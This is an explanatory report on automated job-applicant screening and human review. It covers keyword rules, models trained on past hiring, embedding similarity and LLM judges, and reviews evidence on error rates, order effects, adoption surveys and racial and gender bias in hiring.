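# Human oversight of automated screening in high-stakes hiring

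## How automated screening works and where people review it

Automated screening software scores, ranks or rejects job applicants before a person assesses them. Companies, hospitals, government departments and aid agencies use it on CVs, online tests and, increasingly, first interviews with a chatbot or synthetic voice. Employers usually say that a person stays in charge through human review, meaning that someone examines the screening result and has the power to change it. The reviewer's influence depends heavily on which applications reach them.

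Employers turned to screening software because they receive so many applications. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million real applications that one vendor, pymetrics, assessed between 2018 and 2022, an average of 2,404 per position. A recruiter who spent three minutes on each would need 120 hours, or three working weeks, for one vacancy. Companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), and AI tools have made it easier for jobseekers to send them.

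### From application to offer

Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* that recruiters make a series of decisions when they hire. Software can be used at almost any point in that series. The example below follows a nurse who applies to a large hospital group after eight months away from work to care for a parent. The steps are in a common order, though the order varies between employers.

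The online form opens with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country or holds a nursing licence. Each question has a knockout rule, a fixed condition that rejects anyone who fails it. Some employers call these "kill questions", according to *Key findings* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO drew its findings from talks with more than 30 employers.

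A licence rule is hard to object to, but other rules stand in for qualities the employer cannot observe directly. Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the US, the UK and Germany for *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. Almost half of the companies screened out any CV with an employment gap of more than six months. Such an employer would reject the nurse at this stage without any recruiter knowing, despite a valid licence and years on the ward.

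Suppose the hospital has no such rule. The nurse joins the longlist, which holds everyone who meets the basic requirements, and the software scores the CV. Older tools look for particular words, skills or qualifications. Some newer ones use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and can read, compare and write documents. According to the ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a high score may lead to an interview with the hiring manager, and a score below a set threshold may mean rejection before any recruiter sees the CV.

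The pymetrics data are a rare example of such a threshold in use, although the company scores computer games rather than CVs. For each job, it trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in that role from random profiles in its database. The model then gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, which in effect measures how closely their gameplay resembles that of people who already hold the job. A score above 0.5 counts as "recommend". On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as equivalent to rejection because a hiring manager is unlikely to consider those applicants further.

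Some employers add an automated interview. A chatbot may check by text whether the applicant meets the minimum requirements, or the applicant may record answers to preset questions on video. Software can score the transcript, and the ICO found tools that evaluate the tone and content of speech to predict personality.

The employer then picks applicants from the longlist for assessment or interview, which creates the shortlist. This is often the first time a person reads the nurse's CV. A panel interviews the candidates, compares them and makes an offer. By then, filters may have removed many applicants. Of the business leaders whom Fuller and colleagues consulted, 78% estimated that filters eliminated at least half of their candidates for middle-skill jobs.

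### Who pays for a mistake

A screen can make two kinds of error, which harm different people. It makes a false rejection when it turns away a suitable applicant and a false pass when it lets an unsuitable one through.

Rejected applicants lose income. Bommasani and colleagues cite research linking long-term unemployment to depleted savings and worse physical and mental health, and note that repeated rejection may push some people out of the labour force. The harm can be greater when employers share a vendor. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% received no recommendation for any of them, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. Long-term unemployed people surveyed by Fuller and colleagues had, on average, applied for 44.2 jobs in five years and received 1.2 offers.

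A false pass can harm people outside the hiring process. A poor hire in a sales office mostly costs the employer money, but a poor hire on a hospital ward can injure a patient, and one in a child-protection post in a refugee camp can give a dangerous person access to children. False rejections can harm these people too, because a hospital that turns away good nurses may leave its wards short of staff. Patients and refugees have no application to appeal and usually don't know how the employer chose.

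### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are strong. The tool passes 150 applicants, including 70 of the strong ones.

| | Strong | Not strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70 | 80 (false passes) | 150 |
| Rejected | 30 (false rejections) | 820 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tool is useful because 70 of the 150 applicants it passes are strong, whereas a random selection of 150 would include only about 15 strong applicants. Strong applicants make up 10% of the original pool and 47% of those who pass.

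Suppose a reviewer makes no mistakes with the 150, choosing all 70 strong applicants and rejecting all 80 false passes. The other 30 strong applicants are still lost because the reviewer never sees their applications. More skill, training or time spent on the 150 can't change that, so the process finds at most 70% of the strong applicants.

An employer with ten vacancies may not mind wrongly rejecting some applicants, since it has seven strong candidates for each vacancy. It may not even notice, because employers discover unsuitable candidates who passed the screening at interview or later at work, but their records of who performed well don't include the people they wrongly rejected.

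That blind spot also makes it hard to check a tool's validity, meaning how well its score predicts later job performance. Researchers usually give validity as a correlation from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction). If "strong" in the example means "would do the job well", the correlation between passing the screen and being strong is

(70 × 820 − 80 × 30) ÷ √(150 × 850 × 100 × 900) ≈ 0.51.

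The calculation requires all four cells of the table, but a real employer observes performance only among the people it hires. Even Bommasani and colleagues, who had four million applications, did not measure validity.

The adverse impact ratio compares groups by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. In US practice, a result below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Among pymetrics applicants who reported their race, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. That figure combines all positions. When Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratio for each position separately, about one in ten showed a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, by a statistically significant margin. A tool can have high validity and a poor adverse impact ratio, or the reverse, so neither measure can replace the other.

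### Five places for human review

An employer that promises human review may mean any of five arrangements, and they differ sharply in what they can do for the 30.

The most demanding option is to review every application. A reviewer who reads all 1,000 could in principle recover all 30, but only by forming an independent view, which is difficult. Wilson, Sim and colleagues found in *No Thoughts Just AI* that people working with a biased tool chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Full review is also expensive. The ICO observed a tension between using tools for efficiency and meaningfully involving a person in each decision about each candidate, most noticeably at the point of rejection. Full review is more realistic for small pools. Earlier research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that, with fewer applications, recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the applicants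 in the bottom half of the software's ranking.

Reviewing only the shortlist is far cheaper, and it suits an employer that worries mainly about bad hires. Reviewers can remove the 80 false passes, but they never see the 30 applicants who were wrongly rejected, so the employer has only a weak answer for an applicant who asks whether a person looked at their CV. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* warns employers not to assume that a recruiter's look at the shortlist makes the earlier screening a human decision.

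Other employers set the software to flag doubtful cases, such as scores close to the threshold or CVs in an unusual format. If the tool in the example flagged the 50 applicants just below its cut-off, the reviewer could recover any strong applicants among them. This method works when the tool's mistakes cluster near the cut-off, but it misses strong applicants whom the tool wrongly scores far below it. A simple knockout rule produces no doubtful cases, so the software would not flag the nurse whose eight-month gap fails a six-month rule.

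A reviewer can also read a random sample of the rejected applications. In the example, 30 of the 850 rejected applicants are strong, or about 3.5%, so a sample of 100 would contain three or four. This finds very few of the strong applicants directly, but it shows the employer roughly how many the tool rejects, which can justify changing the threshold or the rule.

Applicants have to start an appeal themselves. The ICO tells jobseekers that UK law gives them the right to contest a decision made without a real person involved, explain their point of view and ask for human review. A rejected applicant can use that right only after learning that software made the decision. Most of the privacy notices the ICO examined were too general to make this clear, often because the employer did not think it was making automated decisions. The ICO also found that many employers already had a standard procedure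 for contesting recruitment decisions. If three of the 30 rejected applicants used it and succeeded, the other 27 would remain rejected.

An employer can combine these arrangements, for instance by reading the whole shortlist and a sample of the rejected applications. The phrase "a person reviews the result" fits all five, so on its own it gives an applicant almost no information.

### How many employers use it, and how many review every rejection

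Estimates of adoption run from about a tenth of employers to nine tenths, largely because surveys count different things.

Stanford HAI puts the share of US employers that use AI screening tools at 90%, and Bommasani and colleagues give over 90% for "hiring algorithms". Both figures appear to come from a 2020 survey reported in *Hidden Workers*. Fuller and colleagues found that 94% of employers used their recruitment software to filter or rank applicants for middle-skill jobs, and 92% for high-skill jobs. But only 63% of employers across the three countries surveyed, and 75% in the US, had such software, so the higher figures can only describe employers that had it. Multiplying those figures by the US share gives roughly 70% of US employers. The survey counted any filter, even a simple degree requirement, and predates the spread of LLMs, so 70% is a reasonable estimate for automated screening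 in the broad sense but not for AI screening.

Surveys that ask about AI by name report much lower use. SHRM, the US association for human-resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it somewhere in HR. In an earlier SHRM survey, of 2,040 HR professionals in February 2025, 43% of organisations used AI in HR, 51% of those used it for recruiting, and 44% of those using it for recruiting used it to screen CVs, which is just under 10% of all organisations. Respondents may well have left out filters inside software they did not think of as AI. When Rutgers' *Shaping the Future of Recruitment* instead asked about 31 "AI-enabled" products, including ones from LinkedIn and Workday, only 38% of organisations used none of them.

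Many of the other figures come from companies that help jobseekers write CVs, and alarming numbers are good for their business. Resume Builder's *7 in 10 Companies Will Use AI in the Hiring Process*, a poll of 948 US business leaders in October 2024, put current use at 51% of companies. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* reported a figure of 57% from Resume.org's poll of 1,399 US workers in August 2025. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a poll of 1,000 US HR staff in March 2026, put it at 73%. The polls asked different people different questions, so the rising figures are poor evidence of a trend.

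In a University of Washington press release about the *No Thoughts Just AI* experiment, its lead author Kyra Wilson made an often-repeated claim about human review. She said that in one survey 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools "don't reject applicants without human review". The release does not name the survey, but the paper cites Resume Builder's 2024 poll and reports that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

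In Resume Builder's poll, 21% of companies let AI reject candidates at all stages without human review, another 50% allowed this only at the initial CV screen, and the remaining 29% kept human oversight of every rejection. The 80% figure therefore counts half of the companies as careful reviewers, even though they let software reject CVs unread at the stage where most applicants leave the process. SHRM combined the first two groups and reported that 71% of companies let AI reject candidates without human oversight.

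Resume.org's 2025 poll had similar results. HR Dive reported that 35% of companies using AI rejected candidates on its recommendation at any stage and 39% did so only at the early stages, leaving about a quarter in neither group. In the MyPerfectResume poll, 65% said AI rejects applicants before a person sees them. A 2026 survey of hiring managers by another CV company, Resume Genius, suggests this is less common. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 19% said AI screens out some candidates under rules that people set, and only 6% said it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review.

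Some of that disagreement may come from managers who misjudge their own systems. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which is based on conversations with employers rather than a poll, concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions and found that some had wrongly classed their tools as decision support. A manager at one of those companies could tell a pollster in good faith that a person reviews every rejection.

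## How software scores a CV and how often it errs

Screening software converts a CV file into text, then scores the text. Four methods are common, and products can combine them: keyword rules, a model trained on past hiring decisions, a measure of similarity between the CV and the job description, and an LLM given both documents. Each method tends to make different errors, so a reviewer who wants to catch them needs to know which method produced the score.

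### Text extraction and keyword rules

The simplest method starts with a parser, a program that extracts the text from the file and sorts it into fields such as job title, dates and qualifications. If the CV is a scan, optical character recognition (OCR) first converts the image of each letter into a character. The employer writes rules about the text. A hospital, for example, might require the words "registered nurse" and add two points for "paediatric".

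Anyone can read such a rule and see why the software rejected a CV. But the rule only matches characters, so a search for "registered nurse" misses an applicant who wrote "RN", and a search for "paediatric" gives two points to a nurse who wrote "no paediatric experience".

In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was trying to add 10,000 officers by the end of the year. According to NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026), the agency used an AI tool to identify recruits with police experience. Those recruits needed only four weeks of online training, while everyone else had to take an eight-week in-person course that covers immigration law and how to handle a gun. Two law enforcement officials told NBC that the tool flagged anyone whose CV contained the word "officer", including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to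 become ICE officers. It put most new applicants in the experienced group, though many had never worked for a police force.

ICE discovered the error in mid-autumn 2025, more than a month into the recruitment drive, and began to review new hires' CVs by hand. NBC did not report who noticed it. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, confirmed a "technological snag" that affected about 200 hires. The department said those hires then reported for full training and that nobody took up enforcement duties without appropriate training. According to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, however, the officials did not know how many recruits had missed the proper course. Whatever technology the tool used, it made the kind of error a crude keyword rule makes. A person reading the CVs would have seen at once that a compliance officer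 is not a police officer, but ICE began its manual review only after hiring these people.

Software can also fail to extract information correctly before it applies any rule. Cortex, made by Thalamus, helps US residency programmes choose the new doctors they will train. From July 2025, the AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, offered it free to every programme that uses its application service. The AAMC said Cortex cut screening time by an average of 50%. Medical schools use more than 40 grading scales, so Cortex uses OCR to read the grades on each applicant's transcript and displays them as percentiles that programmes can compare.

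Some of the grades on display that autumn were wrong. On 6 October, Thalamus acknowledged in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025) that users had reported inaccuracies over the previous week. Ten days later, in *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025), it blamed documents that were of poor quality or the wrong way round. In its own checks before the season, the company had found many transcripts that the software read badly, and had hidden those grades. It counted 10 reported inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer enquiries. It reported accuracy above 99.3% after repairs that included running the affected transcripts through three versions of ChatGPT.

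The 0.7% error rate is per grade, so the share of applicants with at least one wrong grade is higher. If errors were independent, an applicant with seven grades would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrong grade (1 − 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.048). The true share of applicants is probably lower than that, since errors are likely to cluster on a few schools' transcripts.

Thalamus's better defence is that Cortex does not let programmes filter or reject applicants by the extracted grade. Thalamus also said that reviewers found the correct grade in the official documents in every reported case. But reviewers had to compare the display with the transcript to find an error, so the reports leave out any errors missed by reviewers who trusted the display. Applicants couldn't check their extracted grades themselves, because Thalamus did not plan to offer a portal showing them until the following season.

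### Models trained on past hiring decisions

A vendor can also derive the rules from old applications. It collects past CVs along with the outcome of each, such as whether the employer hired the applicant. It turns each CV into numbers, for example years of experience, or a 1 if the CV lists a certain skill and a 0 if it doesn't. A training program then adjusts a weight for each number until the resulting scores separate the successful applicants from the rest as well as possible. In one of the simplest versions, logistic regression, the score is

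P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)),

where the x's are the facts taken from the CV, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. If a hospital usually hired nurses with paediatric experience, that fact gets a positive weight, and every later applicant who has it scores higher.

Such a model learns whom recruiters chose, which may differ from who did the job well. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known failure, an Amazon model that learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". A model can learn any old hiring habit in the same way. If a hospital never interviewed nurses who had taken time out to care for a parent, its records contain no successful nurse with a gap, and the model gives gaps a negative weight. The hospital then keeps rejecting these nurses, and its new records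 seem to confirm the weight.

Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software. They compared the company's production model, Match Score, with nine general-purpose LLMs on roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Their main measure was the ROC AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Match Score reached 0.85 and the best LLMs 0.77.

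The gap nearly disappears at the study's cut-off, which passed everyone who scored at or above the median. At that cut-off, Match Score had an F1 of 0.753 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.749. F1 combines the share of selected candidates who were successful with the share of successful candidates who were selected.

The comparison also favours the company's product in some ways. Eightfold had trained Match Score on earlier hiring data, while the LLMs received only a prompt, the job description and the CV. Newer LLMs have since replaced the ones it tested. More importantly, Eightfold counted candidates as "successful" if they had reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire, so a model that copied recruiters' mistakes would do well on this test. If the recruiters could see Match Score's ratings when they chose, the result would be partly circular.

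Research on medical residency often has the same weakness. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Residency Application Evaluation*, a 2025 review, found only 12 studies, six of which compared the model's output with a ranking made by people. Hassan, Ayad and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Compared to Manual Selection of Prospective Surgical Residents*, found 7% agreement between AI software and the programme director in their choice of interview candidates. Turner, Nyarko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence to Aid in Surgery Resident Selection*, found a correlation of 0.44 between rankings from AI and human file review. These results are a good reason not to replace one method with the other unnoticed, but they can't show which method chose better doctors.

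### Similarity between the CV and the job description

The third method needs no hiring records. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does this for the job description and for each CV, then measures the angle between the two vectors. The usual measure is the cosine of that angle:

cos θ = (A · B) ÷ (‖A‖ × ‖B‖) = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

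Here A is the vector for the job description and B is the vector for the CV. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of each vector's length, so only direction counts. A result near 1 means the texts are very similar.

Suppose each vector had just three numbers, for how much the text is about nursing, children and management. A job on a children's ward might be (3, 2, 0). A nurse's CV of (3, 1, 0) would score

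(3×3 + 2×1 + 0×0) ÷ (√13 × √10) ≈ 0.96,

while an administrator's CV of (1, 0, 3) would score 0.26. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and most of them have no meaning that anyone can name.

This method can match "RN" to "registered nurse" without a rule. Its typical failure is to reward resemblance to the advert, so a CV that repeats the employer's phrases may score above a terser one from a better nurse. It can also miss an important fact. "Licence expired in March" is four words among several hundred and may barely change the vector, even though the nurse can't legally start work. A reviewer who sees 0.81 beside one name and 0.78 beside another has no practical way to find out why the scores differ. These weaknesses make similarity a poor reason to reject someone, though it is a sensible way to search a large database of CVs.

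### An LLM as the judge

Software that uses an LLM puts instructions, the job description and the CV into a prompt, then extracts the score or decision from the LLM's reply. Anzenberg and colleagues, for instance, gave the LLM six criteria, including relevant experience, skills and seniority, and asked it to reason step by step. They also told it not to judge anyone by protected attributes such as race or disability.

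An LLM can handle unusual job titles and layouts that a keyword rule can't. But it produces a score such as 72 as it produces any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, and nothing fixes how much experience a 72 represents. Its typical failure is therefore to give different results when nothing relevant has changed. The campaign group Privacy International tested two AI recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, and found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. It also found little or no explanation of how the platforms turned a CV into a number.

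### How often LLMs pick the better CV

To measure errors, researchers need CVs whose correct ranking they already know. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) made such CVs for *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories and split each into required and preferred qualifications. An LLM then wrote a basic CV that met exactly the requirements. They made weaker versions of it by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones. In each pair, the stronger CV had every qualification the weaker one had and at least one more, so a sound screener should always choose it.

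Nine LLMs judged each pair and could pick either CV or decline to choose. The paper calls the share of correct picks "validity", but this share doesn't measure how a score relates to later job performance. The table gives the share for five of the models. Where there are two figures, the lower is for CVs written with Claude and the higher is for CVs written with Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
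|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The best models were nearly perfect when the gap was wide. The first column matters most in a crowded competition, where Castleman and colleagues expect many applicants to be close to the line between acceptance and rejection. In that column, even the best model failed to pick the better CV in about one pair in ten, and Llama 3.3 did no better than a coin toss.

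Most of these misses were refusals to choose. For GPT-5, refusals made up 90% of errors, so it picked the weaker CV in fewer than 1% of all pairs. The small Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 18%. An employer can use refusals as a safeguard by passing those pairs to a person, but not if it configures the system to rank everyone, as many real systems do.

Castleman and colleagues also tested pairs with equal qualifications, in which one CV was a reworded copy of the other with different signals of race or sex. The correct response was to decline to choose. On software engineering CVs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99% of the time, GPT-5 98% and Llama 3.1 8B 18%. Some models stated that the candidates were equally qualified but then gave a spurious reason for preferring one, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. A reviewer who relied on that explanation would become more confident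 in the choice without having better grounds for it.

Accuracy was lower outside the original test. It was 6 percentage points lower on average for a broader range of occupations, and 9 points lower for real, anonymised CVs posted on Reddit. Claude Sonnet 4 still chose correctly 92% of the time on the real CVs, but Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to 43%.

Larger and newer models generally did better, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably make fewer of these mistakes, though employers may still use older or cheaper ones. The task is also easier than real hiring, where one nurse may have more years on the ward and another a paediatric certificate, and neither is clearly better qualified. A model that fails this test is unfit to screen applicants, but one that passes may still be unable to choose well between candidates like these.

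### How the question changes the answer

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used the same approach to test whether the form of the question matters. They took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, in fields from software to orthopaedic surgery, and wrote 15 versions of a CV for each, 210 in total. Fifteen experts reviewed the intended order of the CVs, and their average agreement was 81%, so that order was itself open to some dispute. Four LLMs whose weights anyone can download then judged every CV 20 times.

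The researchers asked for six kinds of judgement: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two CVs and a ranking of four. Scores out of 100 were the most sensitive to real differences in qualifications, and shortlist-or-reject decisions were the least. For a backend software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic CV an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. But when they asked the same model to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted all three versions every time. An employer who saw only that decision would not have known when a candidate lacked three required qualifications.

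Checklists can also be wrong, although they look safer because a reviewer can compare each tick with the CV. All four models reliably detected added qualifications but were much less reliable when a required one was missing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. A hospital that uses a checklist mainly to catch missing requirements would be relying on these models for the task they did worst.

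When comparing two CVs, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often, and both picked the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues also tried all 24 possible orders of four CVs. The strongest CV was most likely to be picked when it came last, and less likely the nearer it was to the top of the list.

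An employer that feeds in applications alphabetically or by date could therefore favour some applicants because of their surname or the day they applied. It can easily detect the problem by running each pair in both orders and sending any pair with conflicting results to a person. Without the second run, a reviewer sees only one answer and cannot tell whether it depended on the order.

The same score can also mean different things in different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off at which each model's scores best matched its own shortlist decisions, and found it was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. A company that kept its threshold at 60 when it changed models could shortlist different people. Roy and colleagues recommend small pilot studies for each type of job before an employer relies on any of these scores, and it would make sense to repeat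 them whenever the model changes.

### CVs written by LLMs

Applicants use LLMs too, and some evidence suggests that screening software gives them higher scores for it. Privacy International found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones on the platforms it tested, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. Turner and colleagues compared AI-created application files with those of real candidates for surgical training. The AI-created files had a median overall score of 27.51, against 24.46 for the real ones. The CV scores were statistically similar, so the advantage came from other parts of the file.

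Those other parts can decide who gets an interview. Between 74% and 78% of US residency programmes use the personal statement when choosing whom to interview, according to *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements*.

Earlier research suggested that an LLM might favour text it wrote itself, so Castleman and colleagues used both Gemini and Claude to write their CVs. Neither model was consistently more accurate on its own CVs. But both CVs in each pair came from the same LLM, so the experiment could not show whether an LLM would favour its own CV over one written by a person or another model. The evidence for a general preference for machine-written applications is suggestive, but it comes from few products and settings.

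Even for a screener with no such preference, a well-written CV is weaker evidence of a strong applicant than it used to be. Tailoring a CV to a job used to take effort and some understanding of the work, and strong applicants were presumably more likely to do it well. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong, and that 60% of the strong ones and 20% of the others send a carefully tailored CV. The employer receives 240 tailored CVs, of which 60, or 25%, come from strong applicants. If everyone then has an LLM and 90% of each group sends a tailored CV, the employer receives 900, of which 90, or 10%, come from strong applicants. Strong applicants also make up 10% of the whole pool, so tailoring no longer helps the employer identify them.

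The numbers are invented, but the effect occurs with all four scoring methods. An applicant can paste the advert into an LLM and get a CV that contains the right keywords and is close to the job description in vector space. A nurse who writes an honest, plain CV without help may then fall below the threshold. Facts that an employer can check elsewhere, such as a nursing licence or a former manager's reference, remain useful however well the applicant writes.

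## Racial, gender and other bias in automated scoring

A screening tool is biased if it scores one group of applicants lower for reasons unrelated to how well they would do the job. This can happen even if the tool isn't given anyone's race or sex. Bias can enter through a vendor's training records, through facts that stand in for a protected trait, or through the ordinary text that language models learn from.

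### How bias gets into a score

A model trained on past hiring decisions can copy recruiters' prejudices, as Amazon's did when it penalized résumés containing the word "women's". Training on current employees' game results instead, as pymetrics did, may not solve the problem. If an employer's team consists mostly of young men, the model may learn how young men play the games as well as what makes someone good at the job.

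A model can also infer a protected trait from a proxy, a fact that tends to go with it, such as a postcode or a university. Suppose a hospital deletes race from its records, but most of its Black applicants live in two postcodes and past recruiters rejected many of them. A model trained on those decisions can give the postcodes a negative weight and repeat the pattern. Deleting the postcodes may not help much if applicants' schools or previous employers carry the same information. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem with disability, which a model can infer from other details. The nurse's eight-month gap is one such detail, since illness is a common reason for leaving work.

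LLMs and embedding models can acquire a bias without being trained on hiring records. They learn which words tend to occur together in a vast amount of text, including text that links women's names with some jobs and men's names with others. Changing an applicant's name can therefore change the score, and so can changing the way the applicant writes. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which LLMs suggested less prestigious jobs for people who used African American English.

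### Paired-CV tests and the human baseline

In a paired-CV test, researchers submit CVs that differ only in a signal of race, sex or another trait, and compare the outcomes. A consistent gap must come from the signal, because the qualifications are the same. Economists used the method on employers long before anyone tried it on software, so the results for employers and software can be compared.

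*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports the largest such experiment in the US. From October 2019 to April 2021, the researchers sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's biggest companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. The researchers assigned work histories and other details at random so that these would balance out between the groups. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Having a distinctively Black name therefore reduced an applicant's chance of being contacted by about 2.1 percentage points.

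The fifth of companies that discriminated most against Black applicants accounted for nearly half of the contacts those applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women did equally well on average because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women. The contact rate for applicants over 40 was 0.6 percentage points lower than for younger ones.

These figures are an imperfect baseline for human judgement, because some of the companies probably used screening software themselves. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little between the outside systems that ran companies' hiring websites, which suggests that software did not cause most of the differences between companies. The average gap may also understate discrimination elsewhere. White applicants received 9% more contacts than Black applicants in this experiment, compared with 36% more in an earlier review of recent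 US experiments. Very large employers may discriminate less than smaller ones.

### How the results for LLMs changed

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), the best-known test of language models in CV screening, found a strong preference for White names. Wilson and Caliskan added 120 names to more than 500 publicly available CVs and used three embedding models to compare the CVs with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. They then selected the most similar CVs for each job and checked whether one group appeared more often than it should. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and female names in only 11.1%. Black male names did worst and were at a disadvantage to other groups in up to 100% of tests.

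The 85.1% figure is the share of tests that showed a statistically significant preference for White names, not the size of that preference. All three models were derived from the same LLM, Mistral-7B. The result also depended on the choice of names. Changing how Black and White names were matched for frequency could change which group was favored in most tests.

LLMs gave a very different result in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The study used 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and only their names differed. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

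The race gap is the percentage of White-named applicants who got a "yes" minus the percentage of Black-named applicants who did. Only pairs with different answers affect it. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to just the White applicant in 953 pairs and to just the Black applicant in 443, so its gap was

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points.

The table shows half of the models. A plus sign means the model favoured White or male names, and a minus sign means it favoured Black or female names.

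| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
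| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap was almost identical to the one Kline and colleagues found among employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, though two of these results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Of the 12 newer models also tested for gender bias, ten favoured women.

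Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations and suggest that the training developers do after a model has learned from text overcorrected the original bias. They did not test that explanation, and only one of their models dates from 2023. The evidence is stronger for the narrower conclusion that newer LLMs don't show the old preference for White names in this kind of test. Even that may not hold for every system employers use, because many of the models tested were small, the GPT-5 models had their reasoning switched off, and employers usually ask for more than a one-word answer.

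Small average gaps can also hide many arbitrary decisions. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no race gap, yet it gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of the total. Only the White applicant got a "yes" in 871 of these pairs, and only the Black applicant did in 904, so the differences almost cancelled out. Some of this may be random variation, since LLMs don't always give the same answer to the same question. But a small average gap doesn't help an applicant who loses an interview because of their name or by chance.

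### Why different tests disagree

GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to interview, but its salary estimates in a study by Keita and colleagues averaged $899 more for men. That study used 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five mostly older LLMs estimated salaries for them, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in that of a senior HR expert. The male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 1.0% and 2.8%.

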